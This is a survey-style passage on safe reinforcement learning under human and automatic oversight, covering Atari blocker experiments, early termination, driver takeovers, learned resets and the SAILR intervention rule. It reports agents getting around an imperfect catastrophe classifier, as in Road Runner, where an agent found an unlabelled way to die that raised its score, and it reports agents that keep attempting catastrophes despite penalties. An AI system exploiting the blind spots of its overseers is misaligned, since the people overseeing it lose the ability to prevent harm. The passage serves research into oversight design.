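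Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the researchers had to choose some outcomes to treat as catastrophes. Each can be defined in one sentence, and the two overseers agreed on the definitions beforehand. The agent and the classifier were not given these definitions. The experiments therefore test whether a classifier can learn a clear concept from examples. They don't show what happens when overseers disagree about what is dangerous.

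The researchers also used only "locally avoidable" catastrophes, which a change of course at the last moment can still prevent. In Pong, a table-tennis game, they declared the bottom of the screen off limits, and a paddle about to enter that zone can simply move up. Losing a point is not locally avoidable, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. To prevent a locally avoidable catastrophe, the overseer only has to notice that it is about to happen and doesn't need to be good at the game. A car travelling at full speed ten metres from a wall can no longer avoid a crash, so the overseer would have had to block an earlier action that looked harmless.

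### Results in the three games

Without an overseer, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With the scheme, the results were as follows.

| Game | Catastrophe | Safe action after a block | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | Move up | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | The same action without firing | None |
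| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | The agent chooses again | 0.0001 per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

Saunders and colleagues' agents improved faster and scored higher than agents that received penalties but no blocks. The researchers found no sign that blocking made the games harder to learn, which could have happened because the game sometimes receives a different action from the one the agent chose.

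The Pong classifier also worked for agents it had not seen in training. One used a different learning algorithm, and another had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone, so it started with a strong tendency to go there. The classifier blocked every attempt to enter the zone, and the agents still mastered the game. Pong is an easy case, though, because the paddle looks much the same near the bottom of the screen whichever agent is moving it.

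### Penalties that agents forget

The results for the agents without blocks show why the classifier has to stay in place. A person blocked these agents' catastrophes during the first phase, just as in the full scheme, but afterwards they could cause catastrophes and received only a penalty. The penalty exceeded the best score that agents achieved without oversight by 46 points in Pong and 15,000 points in Road Runner, so no later gain could make a catastrophe worthwhile. The agents learned to avoid most catastrophes, but the rate appeared to settle at a low level above zero. The comparison is weaker for Space Invaders, where the learning algorithm reduced every reward to +1 or −1 and made a large penalty impossible.

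*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) had already described this problem. Even in toy tasks, agents periodically returned to catastrophic states because they had forgotten about them. Once an agent avoids a danger, its new experience no longer contains examples of it. Training on that experience can erase what the network learned about the danger, and the agent then has to cause the catastrophe again to relearn how to avoid it.

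Saunders and colleagues tested whether forgetting was the cause in Pong. The agent picked its actions partly at random, so it might have proposed an occasional catastrophic action by chance. They took an agent still protected by the classifier and counted the catastrophic actions it proposed per episode, with and without random choice and with learning on or off.

| | Learning on | Learning off |
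|---|---|---|
| Actions chosen partly at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Most probable action always chosen | 0.079 | 0 |

When chance was removed from the agent's choices while it was still learning, the rate of catastrophic attempts rose to about one in 13 episodes, which suggests that chance wasn't the main cause. Only switching off learning reduced the rate. In the ordinary agent, the probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten, long after it had mastered the game. This agent was still receiving a penalty for every attempt, so the penalties alone didn't permanently teach it to avoid catastrophic actions.

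Lipton and colleagues' remedy is a second network that predicts how likely a catastrophe is in the near future. The agent's learning target includes a penalty based on this prediction, so avoiding catastrophes doesn't depend only on what the agent remembers. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, instead stored dangerous and safe experiences separately and trained on equal numbers of each, so that the rare dangerous ones kept appearing in training. In their simulated control tasks, an unprotected agent went on causing catastrophes after its performance had levelled off. Agents with the divided memory caused far fewer, even in tasks where blocking came too late to prevent a catastrophe.

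Algorithms with written cost limits can forget too. In *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025), agents trained with CPO forgot more when their environment changed than agents trained with elastic weight consolidation, a method that protects the network parameters most important for earlier tasks. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) reports that CPO and two Lagrangian methods also forgot more than methods designed to prevent forgetting, though they kept costs lower. A combination of the two approaches had the lowest cost and the second-lowest forgetting, but earned less reward. Unlike the agents in these experiments, which faced changing environments, the Pong agent forgot while playing the same game throughout.

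### Road Runner and the wrong labels

Road Runner was harder because the catastrophe, dying, could raise the agent's score. An agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where it can score more points than on the second. The first version of the classifier prevented the usual form of this trick, and deaths were rare early in training. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way to die that looked different from the classifier's training examples. The death rate then rose until it was almost as high as it was without oversight.

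A person watching at that point would have recognised the danger immediately. The overseer's notion of danger covered every death on the first level, but the classifier had learned only from the situations that a beginner got into during the first few hours. As an agent improves, it reaches new situations, and the classifier may be wrong about them. If the classifier fails to block a dangerous action that earns a high reward, the agent may eventually find that action through random exploration and will then learn to repeat it. The Pong classifier held up against an agent that sought out danger, so the incentive alone doesn't explain the failure in Road Runner, where the variety of possible deaths also mattered.

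After this failure, Saunders and colleagues found mistakes in the labels for the roughly 20,000 frames of training data. They spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the classifier. The average death rate fell from 2,000 to 100 per million frames, compared with 5,000 without oversight. This is a single before-and-after comparison, so some of the improvement might have come from the retraining itself.

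The overseers were researchers who had defined a catastrophe themselves, and they still mislabelled some frames. Less involved overseers would presumably make more mistakes, and operators of real robots also differ in how early they step in. The researchers cleaned the labels for Space Invaders as well, so the perfect record in that game doesn't show that uncorrected labels would have been good enough.

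To find the mistakes, they reviewed episodes and looked for frames where the classifier disagreed with the person's label. This works well for inconsistent labels. If a person blocks 50 similar situations and lets the 51st through, the classifier will probably disagree with the 51st label. It works much less well if the person overlooks the same danger every time, because the classifier will learn the same mistake and agree with the labels.

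*BEE* (2026), which trains robots with human corrections, uses inconsistency in another way. It found that the corrections were reliable for some aspects of a movement and variable for others. An operator guiding a gripper might, for example, always correct its height but vary in how they turn it. The method predicts both the correction and its consistency, then keeps the robot close to the human's choice only where people are consistent. It succeeded in 91.2% of attempts on average, compared with 57.5% for the better of two competing methods. But like the search for disagreements, it would treat an error that people always make as reliable guidance.

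### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labour with a simple formula:

C = t × ρ × N

The total time a person spends watching is C = t × ρ × N, where t is the time needed to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations the person has to watch for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so C was 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

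The overseer needed so little time because a new agent often tries to enter the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen. After about 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had learned to avoid it, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the overseer had started with an agent that was already this careful, collecting the same 120 examples to train the classifier would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds. That is about 110 days of continuous watching, or 333 eight-hour working days.

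The same effect occurs in the corridor example. An overseer who wants 120 examples of sliding loads needs to watch about 600 trips if the robot always takes corridor A. If the robot has learned to prefer B and takes A on only one trip in a hundred, the overseer has to watch about 60,000. As the agent becomes safer, the overseer has to watch more trips for each example of danger. A better learning algorithm can therefore increase the labour, since the agent stops making mistakes before there are enough of them to train the classifier.

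This happened in Space Invaders on a small scale. The agent starts at the left of the screen, and after a few blocks it learned to stay to the left of the first barrier. The overseer then rarely had a chance to block a shot at the other barriers. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting those examples would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes with the agent in the middle or on the right.

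That doesn't help if nobody knows where the dangers are or how to get to them. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the relevant rooms. Watching them would take at least a year, or about two and a half years at Pong's 0.8 seconds per frame. Saunders and colleagues conclude that their version of the scheme would not scale even to other Atari games. In the 2020 interview, Saunders added that handing over completely may be impossible in many domains, because an agent can meet new kinds of situations late in training. Somebody then has to keep watching, or the system has to recognise a new situation and call the person back.

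The formula also leaves out the problem of reaction time. Saunders and colleagues assume people need at least 0.1 seconds per observation, and they had to slow the games down for the overseers. Nobody can slow down traffic this way, and Saunders acknowledged that safety drivers can find it hard to notice a problem and intervene in time.

### Attempts to reduce the labour

One remedy suggested in 2017 was to give the agent a model of its environment, so it could predict some dangers without experiencing them. Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, combined such a model with a human overseer. Their agent first explores at random for 50 episodes and learns to predict what its actions will do. For the next 150 episodes, it plans by simulating many random sequences of actions and taking the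 first step of the best one. An ordinary model-free agent uses the successful episodes from this period as a starting point and trains for another 1,000 episodes. The person watches only the first 25 episodes, up to 1,000 steps, before a classifier takes over.

The researchers tested this method on a 4 × 4 grid with a fire to avoid and on an island surrounded by water, and counted the catastrophes during training.

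| | 4 × 4 grid | Island |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free agent | 162 | 188 |
| Model-free agent with classifier | 54 | 157 |
| Hybrid agent | 49 | 100 |
| Hybrid agent with classifier | 7 | 22 |

In both tasks, the hybrid agent without a classifier had fewer catastrophes than the model-free agent with one. Much of the improvement therefore came from faster learning, which gave the agent less time to make mistakes.

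The hybrid method also seems to have needed less labelling. On the island, its classifier caught every dangerous action in a test set after 1,000 labelled steps, and 81% of its blocks were justified. A classifier trained on data from the model-free agent needed 2,000 steps to reach similar figures. Prakash and colleagues think the hybrid's data were better because its early exploration was more random. More random exploration probably also meant a lower ρ. The hybrid agent still entered the water 22 times, although its classifier had missed nothing in the test set. Prakash and colleagues note that a classifier can hardly learn to block every unsafe action in states the agent has never visited, and they acknowledge that their environments were small and simple.

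Xu and colleagues used a learned model to prevent catastrophes that are not locally avoidable. Before each action, their program simulates the next few steps under the agent's current policy, and a classifier checks every simulated state for danger. If it finds any, a planner chooses a safer action. In one task, a puck has to cross a surface without touching a forbidden area. One version of the puck can stop within a single step, while the other needs about a dozen steps to stop from full speed. A version of HIRL with the same classifier protected only the puck that could stop in one step. Looking ahead almost eliminated catastrophes for both, but the designers had to know roughly how far ahead the program should look in each task.

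Looking ahead also makes the person's job easier, because the overseer only has to label the obstacle as dangerous and the program works out which earlier actions lead there. Each label took about 0.1 seconds instead of 0.8. The oversight phase still lasted three hours in the simpler tasks and five in the harder ones, long enough for more than 100,000 labels at that speed. To collect enough dangerous examples, Xu and colleagues withheld the penalty for catastrophes during this phase, so the agent wouldn't learn to avoid the obstacle too soon, and sometimes started the agent near it. Both steps lower ρ, in line with the formula. On a real machine, withholding the penalty would also mean deliberately letting the agent keep attempting dangerous actions and relying on the overseer to catch them all.

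Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) avoided live blocking in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Their agent had to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge. Contractors first explored the arena carefully for 160 hours in total, and a network learned to predict what the agent would see after any series of actions. People then spent 10 hours rating clips generated by this network, including some that ended close to the edge. The resulting agent had 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than a standard model-free agent, and most of the remaining falls were the contractors' own mistakes. It collected two of the three apples on average. The method took 170 hours of human time, compared with 4.5 hours for Pong, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Its advantage is that nobody has to react within a fraction of a second.

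Another option is to start with an agent that can already do the task roughly. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018), in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, had a person land a simulated drone several times while a network learned to imitate the landings. The person then watched the network fly and took over with a joystick whenever it went wrong. Adding these takeovers to the training data gave better landings than demonstrations alone and required 32% less data on average. The takeovers are efficient because they come from situations the network can't yet handle. But the person has to be able to fly the drone, whereas the Pong overseer only had to recognise the bottom of the screen.

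*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) automates most of the takeovers while training a real robot arm on five tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. A separate learning program decides when the arm follows its own policy and when it gets help, either from a controller that steers it back towards a successful demonstration or from a program with instructions for the task. A person controlled the arm in 0.77% of training steps, compared with 54.03% for an earlier method that relies on human corrections. Success rates were also higher, at 89.67% against 83.67%.

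The arm still received some form of help in 56.04% of steps, so nearly all of the saving comes from replacing the person with software. Someone has to provide that software, and when Lin and colleagues removed the task program in two of the tasks, the arm never learned to complete either without human help. A person also remains on hand as a safety backup and takes over mainly early in training, when the arm is most likely to do something dangerous. The 0.77% figure covers only the steps that a person controlled, not the time someone had to spend watching, which the 2017 formula was meant to estimate.

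## Ending the episode at danger: early termination and a car trained by its safety driver

An overseer can stop the agent without supplying a safe alternative, which blocking an action requires, or being able to do the task, which taking over requires. If a person ends the episode just before a delivery robot reaches a staircase, losing the rest of the episode's reward may be enough to teach the robot to avoid the stairs.

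A program can also end the episode, for example when the agent's accumulated cost passes a limit. Researchers had long used such stops to speed up training. A simulated walking robot restarts as soon as it falls, so it doesn't waste time thrashing on the floor. In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) worked out when early termination solves the same problem as an explicit cost limit.

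### The early-terminated process

Sun and colleagues start from a constrained Markov decision process and remove the constraint. A counter, b, adds up the costs that the agent has incurred so far in the episode. While b is at or below the limit C, everything works as before. Once b exceeds C, the agent moves to an end state, sₑ, which it can never leave, and receives a termination reward, rₑ, instead of the usual one:

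next state = T(s, a) if b ≤ C, otherwise sₑ

reward = r(s, a) if b ≤ C, otherwise rₑ

Here T(s, a) is the state that normally follows action a in state s. The new problem has no constraint, so any standard learning algorithm can work on it. With C = 0, the episode ends at the first violation.

The main result is that if rₑ is low enough, the best policy in this process is also the best policy in the constrained problem. A policy that stays within the limit never reaches the end state, so it earns the same in both problems. A policy that breaks the limit earns its normal rewards until the violation and then receives rₑ, so rₑ only has to outweigh what the policy could earn before then. If an episode lasts at most 100 steps and each reward is between 0 and 1, that is at most 100 points. Any rₑ below −100 therefore makes a violating policy's total negative, while every policy within the limit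 earns at least 0. Any sufficiently low rₑ works, whereas a fixed penalty per unit of cost can be too low at 19 and too high at 21.

The proof assumes that the environment is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same outcome. It also assumes that the limit applies to every trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions in an episode. Sun and colleagues first write the limit as one on expected cost, which is less strict. The two limits are equivalent if the policy is also deterministic, because it then always produces the same trajectory from a given start.

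When outcomes are random, a very low rₑ can make the robot too cautious. Suppose corridor B also leads to a spill on one trip in a thousand, and the robot can stay at its starting point for a reward of 0. A trip through B is then worth 5.994 + 0.001rₑ, so if rₑ is below −5,994, the robot never leaves. Sun and colleagues saw a milder form of this in their experiments, where lower values of rₑ reduced both costs and rewards. They used −10 in their mazes and −1 elsewhere.

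A termination reward can also be too high. In the mazes, the agent lost 0.1 points per step until it found the target, so an agent that wandered safely for all 32 steps of an episode without finding it lost 3.2 points. With an rₑ of −1, that agent could have scored higher by walking straight into the lava.

### Forbidden states the agent can ignore

Stops can also make learning faster, because the agent doesn't need to learn how to behave in places where it should never be. Sun and colleagues measure this by regret, the total reward that an algorithm misses while learning, compared with following the best policy from the start. They consider deterministic problems in which some states are forbidden and an agent that enters the forbidden region can't get out again. If S is the set of all states and S_c the set of forbidden ones, the worst-case regret without early termination is larger than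 with it by a factor of at least

|S| / (|S| − |S_c| + 1)

The 1 in the denominator counts the end state, which replaces all the forbidden states. With 100 states of which 40 are forbidden, the ratio is 100/61, or about 1.64. If 90 are forbidden, the ratio rises to about 9.1. With one forbidden state, the ratio is 1, so there is no gain.

The ratio of 1.64 compares worst cases from two different problems, so it does not predict how much faster an agent would learn a particular task. The lower bound for ordinary constrained learning relies on an example with a limit so loose that every policy satisfies it. The calculation also ignores the steps saved by stopping episodes early, which could make the actual gain larger.

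### A stop is a different rule from an average

The two corridors involve chance, so the equivalence result doesn't cover them. Suppose a spill ends the run before the robot arrives. Corridor A then gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.8 and rₑ with probability 0.2, for an average of 8 + 0.2rₑ, while B still gives 6. If rₑ is 0, the robot chooses A, even though one run in five ends in a spill. It switches to B only when rₑ is below −10.

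If p is again the probability of taking corridor A, the average value of a trip is

6 + p(2 + 0.2rₑ)

This is a straight line in p, so the best choice is p = 1 when rₑ is above −10 and p = 0 when it is below. At exactly −10, every p is equally good. The best policy under an average limit of 0.05 spills per trip is p = 0.25, but no value of rₑ makes that the only optimum. A designer who wants to allow some spills therefore can't express this by ending the run at each one, whatever termination reward they choose.

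A counter makes it possible to allow a fixed number of spills. Suppose an episode is now a day of 20 trips and the robot may spill one load a day, which equals the old average. The first spill has no consequences, and the second ends the day. The policy that takes A at random on a quarter of all trips would exceed this budget on 26% of days. A better policy takes A until the first spill and B for the rest of the day. It never exceeds the budget, and its average reward is 6.99 per trip, just below the 7 possible under the average limit.

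But the robot can follow this policy only if it knows how many loads it has spilled. If its choice can't depend on the spill count or the time of day, any use of corridor A risks a second spill, and a low enough rₑ makes it take B on every trip. The equivalence result covers only policies that ignore the counter. For tasks with a budget, Sun and colleagues therefore say that the agent should also observe the remaining budget and time.

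Sun and colleagues avoided this complication in most of their experiments by setting the budget to zero. Two of the tasks came from Safety Gym, where the usual limits were 25 and 50, and a third involved collecting apples among bombs. Their method achieved high rewards at low cost in all three. On the car task, ending the episode at the first violation led to higher rewards and lower costs than giving the agent a budget and telling it how much was left. But a zero budget is stricter than the original problem and can make a task impossible. They give the example of an agent that starts inside a closed ring of forbidden ground and must cross it once to get out. With a budget of 1, the agent can learn to do this. With a budget of zero, every crossing ends the episode, so the agent never learns about the world outside.

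### A car that learns from its driver's takeovers

Even with a zero budget, an automatic stop ends the episode only after the first violation, so on a road a person has to end it before the car hits anything. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues trained a car this way in *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), and describe it as the first real car driven by deep reinforcement learning.

The car, a 500 kg two-seater electric Renault Twizy, drove on a 250-metre stretch of private road. Its policy received images from one forward-facing camera, along with the current speed and steering angle, and chose a new steering angle and target speed. The reward was forward speed, so the total reward for an episode reflected the distance travelled. When the car left its lane and could no longer recover, the safety driver took control and the episode ended. The episode also ended if the car exceeded 10 km/h. After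 each episode, the driver returned the car to the centre of the lane, which took about 10 seconds, while the on-board computer spent about 25 seconds updating the policy.

Kendall and colleagues compared two versions of the agent against two simple baselines, driving straight at constant speed and steering at random. One version learned directly from the camera's pixels, while the other first used a second network to compress each image into a short list of numbers.

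| | Training episodes | Training distance | Training time | Takeovers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random steering | – | – | – | 34 |
| Straight ahead | – | – | – | 11 |
| Learning from pixels | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 min | 1 |
| Learning from compressed images | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 min | 0 |

After 15 minutes of training, during which it drove less than the length of the road, the better version drove the whole road without a takeover. These are each version's best results on a single quiet road, and the researchers had already tuned the algorithm's settings in a simulator.

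A takeover carried no penalty (rₑ = 0), so the car lost only the distance it would otherwise have covered. With a discount factor of 0.9, driving forever at constant speed is worth ten steps of reward, so that is about the most the car could lose in a takeover. This was enough to deter the car from leaving its lane because doing so brought no advantage. In corridor A, by contrast, the robot earns more by taking a risk, and a termination reward of 0 doesn't deter it. The reward for speed was also essential, since a car that learned from emergency stops alone could avoid them by staying parked.

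Kendall and colleagues point out that the reward doesn't include a destination, and that a car rewarded for distance without takeovers might avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in the UK, which cross oncoming traffic. Takeovers also become rarer as the car improves, so it learns less from each kilometre. The overseers in Pong had the same problem when their agent stopped making mistakes.

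Drivers also took control for reasons unrelated to bad driving, such as someone else wanting to use the road. The algorithm would have counted these takeovers as failures, so the driver could select an "undo" command, which discarded the episode and restored the policy to its earlier state. This corrects the error only if the driver notices and reports each such takeover.

### Takeovers from cars already on the road

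Manufacturers can now collect far more takeovers from customers and test drivers, but no one presses undo to discard the irrelevant ones. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 11,162 takeovers from vehicles driving in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each recording covers the 30 seconds before and after the driver stepped in. In the raw data, 35.8% of takeovers were about navigation, such as a car missing its turn, and 22.3% were about avoiding obstacles. Many takeovers are therefore better evidence of where the driver wanted to go than of danger.

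Unlike the Twizy, these cars also learn from what the driver did after taking control. The obvious method, training the driving model to imitate the recorded path, can teach it bad behavior. If the driver took over late, a path that starts three seconds before the takeover contains three seconds of the car's mistake followed by the correction, so the model learns to make the mistake first. If the takeover was unnecessary, the model learns to abandon a good plan.

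Ren and colleagues instead generate alternatives to the recorded path. Some copy the driver's correction but start it 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier, while others are variations on the car's own plans. A scoring network learns to give higher scores to paths that resemble good human driving and lower scores to the recorded path in the six seconds before a takeover. If an alternative scores clearly better, it replaces the recorded path as the example to imitate. This is supervised training on stored data, so the car doesn't have to explore on the road.

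The test used 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from other takeovers. The original model completed 70.87% of them successfully, direct imitation raised this to 75.30%, and the new method raised it to 81.60%. In scenes where other vehicles cut in, direct imitation slightly lowered the success rate, from 86.94% to 84.90%, while the new method raised it to 92.65%.

When the researchers allowed the timing of corrections to shift by only half a second, the success rate was 75.25%. With five shifts of up to 2.5 seconds, it was 81.48%, which fits the suspicion that drivers often step in late. The method replaced about a third of the recorded paths before takeovers, and a version with looser rules, which replaced 78%, did worse. The other vehicles in these tests followed their recorded routes and couldn't react to the car, so success on a real road might differ.

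The scoring network marks down the driving before every takeover, justified or not. *DRARL* (2025) tries to separate justified takeovers from unjustified ones. It searches each recording for road users whose movements explain why the driver stepped in, then trains the car on similar situations. If it finds none, it discards the takeover as casual. This should remove many false alarms, but it might also discard a takeover made for a good reason the program can't detect, such as a patch of ice. According to Ren and colleagues, other recent work collects takeovers in simulators, and *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) adds written explanations of what was going wrong before each one.

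### What an agent misses when every mistake ends the episode

An agent that restarts after every mistake sees only a small part of its environment. Sun and colleagues show this with an agent that moves at random from the centre of a maze containing lava. The agent gets almost everywhere if it can walk through the lava. If lava ends the episode, it mostly stays near the start, so the rest of the maze is unfamiliar when it finally gets there.

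To solve this, they added a network that summarises the agent's last few steps, which they expected to help it apply what it had learned in one place to another. This agent succeeded in 10 of 10 runs in their easy maze and 8 of 10 in the hard one. TD3, the standard algorithm they built it on, succeeded in 2 of 10 in each maze, and CPO in 4 of 10 in the easy maze and none in the hard one. But the effect of ending episodes early depends on the task. When they trained simulated walking robots, neither TD3 nor their version learned to walk unless falling ended the episode.

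Restarting also gives the agent less practice where it fails. A robot that goes back to the start whenever it touches a door frame has few chances to learn to get through the door. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let simulated robots continue after a collision and reset them only after a set number of collisions. Each collision still carried a 10-point penalty, and the algorithm treated it as the end of the episode when estimating future reward, so later success couldn't make up for it.

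Robots that were reset after every second collision reached success rates of 50%, 70% and 80% with at least 36.7% less training than robots that were reset after every collision. In an environment they hadn't seen, their success rate was 80%, against 74% for the others. Throughout training, robots allowed 50 collisions before a reset did worse than those reset immediately. A robot stuck against a wall can hit it dozens of times, and these near-identical failures crowd out more useful experience.

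This need not conflict with the finding that a zero budget worked best in the Safety Gym car task, because Wang and colleagues changed only the timing of the robot's resets to the start. A single collision still counted as failure in every test. Designers can therefore forbid any violation in the finished policy without resetting the robot after each one in training. On a real robot, this makes sense only for harmless bumps, not for falls down a staircase.

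Resetting the machine also takes a person's time. The driver of the Twizy could easily spare ten seconds per episode, but a robot arm that needs thousands of attempts could occupy someone for weeks. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CRONOS*, measured in simulation what happens when resets are less frequent. They trained two large pretrained models, OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Each task had the form "put this object on that plate" and lasted 80 steps.

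| Objects put back in place | OpenVLA success | SpatialVLA success |
|---|---|---|
| Before every task | 65% | 65% |
| Every 4 tasks | 37% | 25% |
| Every 32 tasks | 0% | 2% |

As the arm worked, the objects drifted apart and eventually fell off the table or out of reach, leaving the agent nothing to learn from. Untidy scenes slow training but prepare the agent to handle such scenes later. When Wu and colleagues compared the finished policies, those trained with a reset every four tasks coped better with unfamiliar arrangements of objects and new sequences of tasks than those trained with constant resets.

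### Teaching the agent to reset itself

An agent that could learn to undo its actions would not need a person waiting beside it. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) train two policies that take turns. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy tries to restore the starting state. The reset policy has its own reward, which is high in states that resemble the start.

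The reset policy also helps screen the forward policy's actions. It has an estimate, Q, of the reset reward that will follow a given action. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one 0, Q estimates the probability of getting back. Before the forward policy acts, the program checks Q, and if it is below a threshold, the program cancels the action and hands control to the reset policy. A person resets the environment only after the reset policy has failed a set number of times. The idea is close to Moldovan and Abbeel's definition of safety as the ability to return home, but here the agent learns what it can return from, and the permitted area grows as it gets better at returning.

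In the corridor example, suppose a reset succeeds if the robot returns with its load intact, and a spill can't be undone. Q is then 0.8 for corridor A and 1 for corridor B. A threshold of 0.9 rules out A, while one of 0.7 allows it on every trip. Like the termination reward, the threshold can't produce a policy that uses A a quarter of the time.

Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method in simulation. A robot that pushed a puck to a target eventually earned as much reward as one that was manually reset after every episode, with half as many manual resets. A two-legged robot running on a cliff needed about a tenth as many and earned more reward, since it spent less time lying at the bottom. Allowing the reset policy four attempts instead of one before a manual reset cut manual resets on the pushing task by a further factor of 2.5, but reduced the reward by up to a quarter. The method needs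 good estimates of Q. With a single network, the pushing robot failed to learn the task and still needed many resets, so most experiments used 20 networks and cancelled an action if any of them gave a value below the threshold.

As with written costs, the agent still has to learn from accidents, which Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge. They also treat all manual resets as equally bad, although a broken wine glass is worse than a block pushed out of reach.

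Without a person to call, a single mistake can end the training for good. If an agent has a probability ε of getting permanently stuck at each step, the probability that it is still free after t steps is (1 − ε)ᵗ. With ε = 0.001, this is 37% after 1,000 steps and 0.7% after 5,000. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) tested learned resets in simulated environments that varied in how easy it was to get stuck. In the hardest version of a navigation task, agents with learned resets ended up trapped in nearly every run. When the trap was weakened just enough for agents to escape, none ended up trapped, although the layout was the same. These agents had no outside help, so the experiment shows why the method needs its manual resets as a last resort, and doesn't count against the original design.

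In the *CRONOS* experiments, learned resets did no better than resetting every 32 tasks, because putting objects back was as hard for the arm to learn as the tasks themselves. A simple program that reset the scene whenever an object was out of reach raised SpatialVLA's success rate from 14% to 64%. The program can move the object in a simulator, but with a real robot someone has to retrieve it by hand.

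Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, measured how much work is left for that person. They built a small robot arm with one policy that moves a cube into a tray and another that takes it out again, so that each resets the other. In a first ten-minute session, the arm made 11 attempts, succeeded in six and needed help once. Failed attempts took up 56% of the time the policies were running. They then compared two rules for calling a person. Under the first, the arm called only when the cube was out of reach. Under the second, it also called after two failures in a row, which led to twice as many calls per success and saved no time. Failures didn't come in runs. After a failed attempt to put the cube in the tray, the next succeeded 8 times out of 13, about the same as the overall rate of 28 in 47. This is weak evidence about when a learning robot should ask for help, because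 there were only five sessions and the policies had stopped learning.

Machines can do some of the resetting. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) describes earlier work in which a second robot resets and protects a humanoid while it learns. In *ENPIRE* (2026), AI coding agents wrote reset routines for real robots. In one routine, the robot finds a graphics card it has plugged into a circuit board, pulls it out and returns it to its starting place.

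All these methods need a definition of the starting state, and that definition can be as incomplete as a cost function. In the cliff experiments, the reset reward depended on the robot's position, whether it was standing and how much effort it used. A household robot with the same reward could knock over a vase on its way out, return to its starting point and still count as successfully reset.

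## Automatic overseers built from a cost function

In the learned resets of Eysenbach and colleagues, a program oversees the agent and cancels any action that it predicts will be too hard to undo. Designers who have a written cost function can build a similar overseer for every danger the function covers. This overseer estimates how much cost an action will lead to and hands control to a backup policy if the estimate is too high. It works without a human watching the agent, but the designers need a cost function, a backup policy and a way to predict costs.

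### Comparing each action with a backup policy

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, present SAILR, an automatic overseer built from a cost function. They assume that designers know which states are unsafe and that an agent can't leave an unsafe state after entering it. Entering an unsafe state has a cost of 1, and everything else has a cost of 0, so a policy's expected cost is its probability of entering an unsafe state, discounted so that later entries count for less.

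Let μ be the backup policy and Q(s, a) the expected cost of taking action a in state s and then following μ. The overseer compares this with Q(s, μ), the expected cost if μ chooses the current action as well:

excess cost = Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ)

If the excess is above a threshold η, the backup policy takes over. Otherwise the agent's action goes ahead.

Suppose the backup policy in the two-corridor example always takes B. Corridor A has an expected cost of 0.2 and B a cost of 0, so A's excess cost is 0.2. With a threshold of 0.1, the overseer blocks A on every trip, and with a threshold of 0.3 it always allows A. As with learned resets, no threshold makes the robot use A a quarter of the time. The result also depends on the backup policy. If that policy always took A, A's excess cost would be 0 and the overseer would never intervene, even with a threshold of 0.

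Measuring danger relative to the backup policy helps in situations that are already bad. Suppose a car is skidding and the backup policy has a 60% chance of crashing. An overseer that blocked every action with a crash probability above 10% would reject an action that lowered the risk to 50%. SAILR allows that action. Wagener and colleagues argue that rules with an absolute threshold, including the one in Eysenbach and colleagues' method, can be too conservative when the backup policy is of little use.

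### A stop for the learner, a rescue for the robot

After an intervention, the backup policy steers the real robot to safety, but the learning algorithm receives a record in which the episode ended with the rejected action, a penalty and no further reward. This surrogate problem has no cost limit, and any ordinary learning algorithm can be used on it. Both points also hold for the early-terminated process of Sun and colleagues, but in the surrogate problem the episode ends before the accident.

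A small penalty is enough when the robot is stopped earlier. When only a spill ended the run, the termination reward had to be below −10 to deter the robot from corridor A, because four trips in five went well. An overseer with a threshold of 0.1 interrupts every attempt to use A, so with a penalty of 1, A is worth −1 and B is worth 6.

Wagener and colleagues prove that if every blocked action has a permitted alternative in the same state, any penalty above zero is enough to ensure that the best policy in the surrogate problem never triggers the overseer. If a policy sometimes triggers the overseer, replacing each blocked action with a permitted one preserves the reward collected up to that point, avoids the penalty and may add reward later, since rewards in this setting are never negative. SAILR's rule always leaves a permitted alternative if η is at least 0, because the lowest estimated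 cost of any action can't exceed the backup policy's average.

Under other rules, the robot may reach a state where every action is interrupted. Suppose it earns 1 point for rolling onto a ramp, where the overseer interrupts whatever it does next. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a penalty of 1 for the interruption, the ramp is worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, more than the 0 for staying away. The robot therefore learns to use the ramp, and without the overseer it rolls off the end. A penalty of 2 would prevent this. But if the interruption came 50 steps after the reward, the penalty would have to exceed 194, and very large penalties can make learning unstable.

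### Guarantees with and without the overseer

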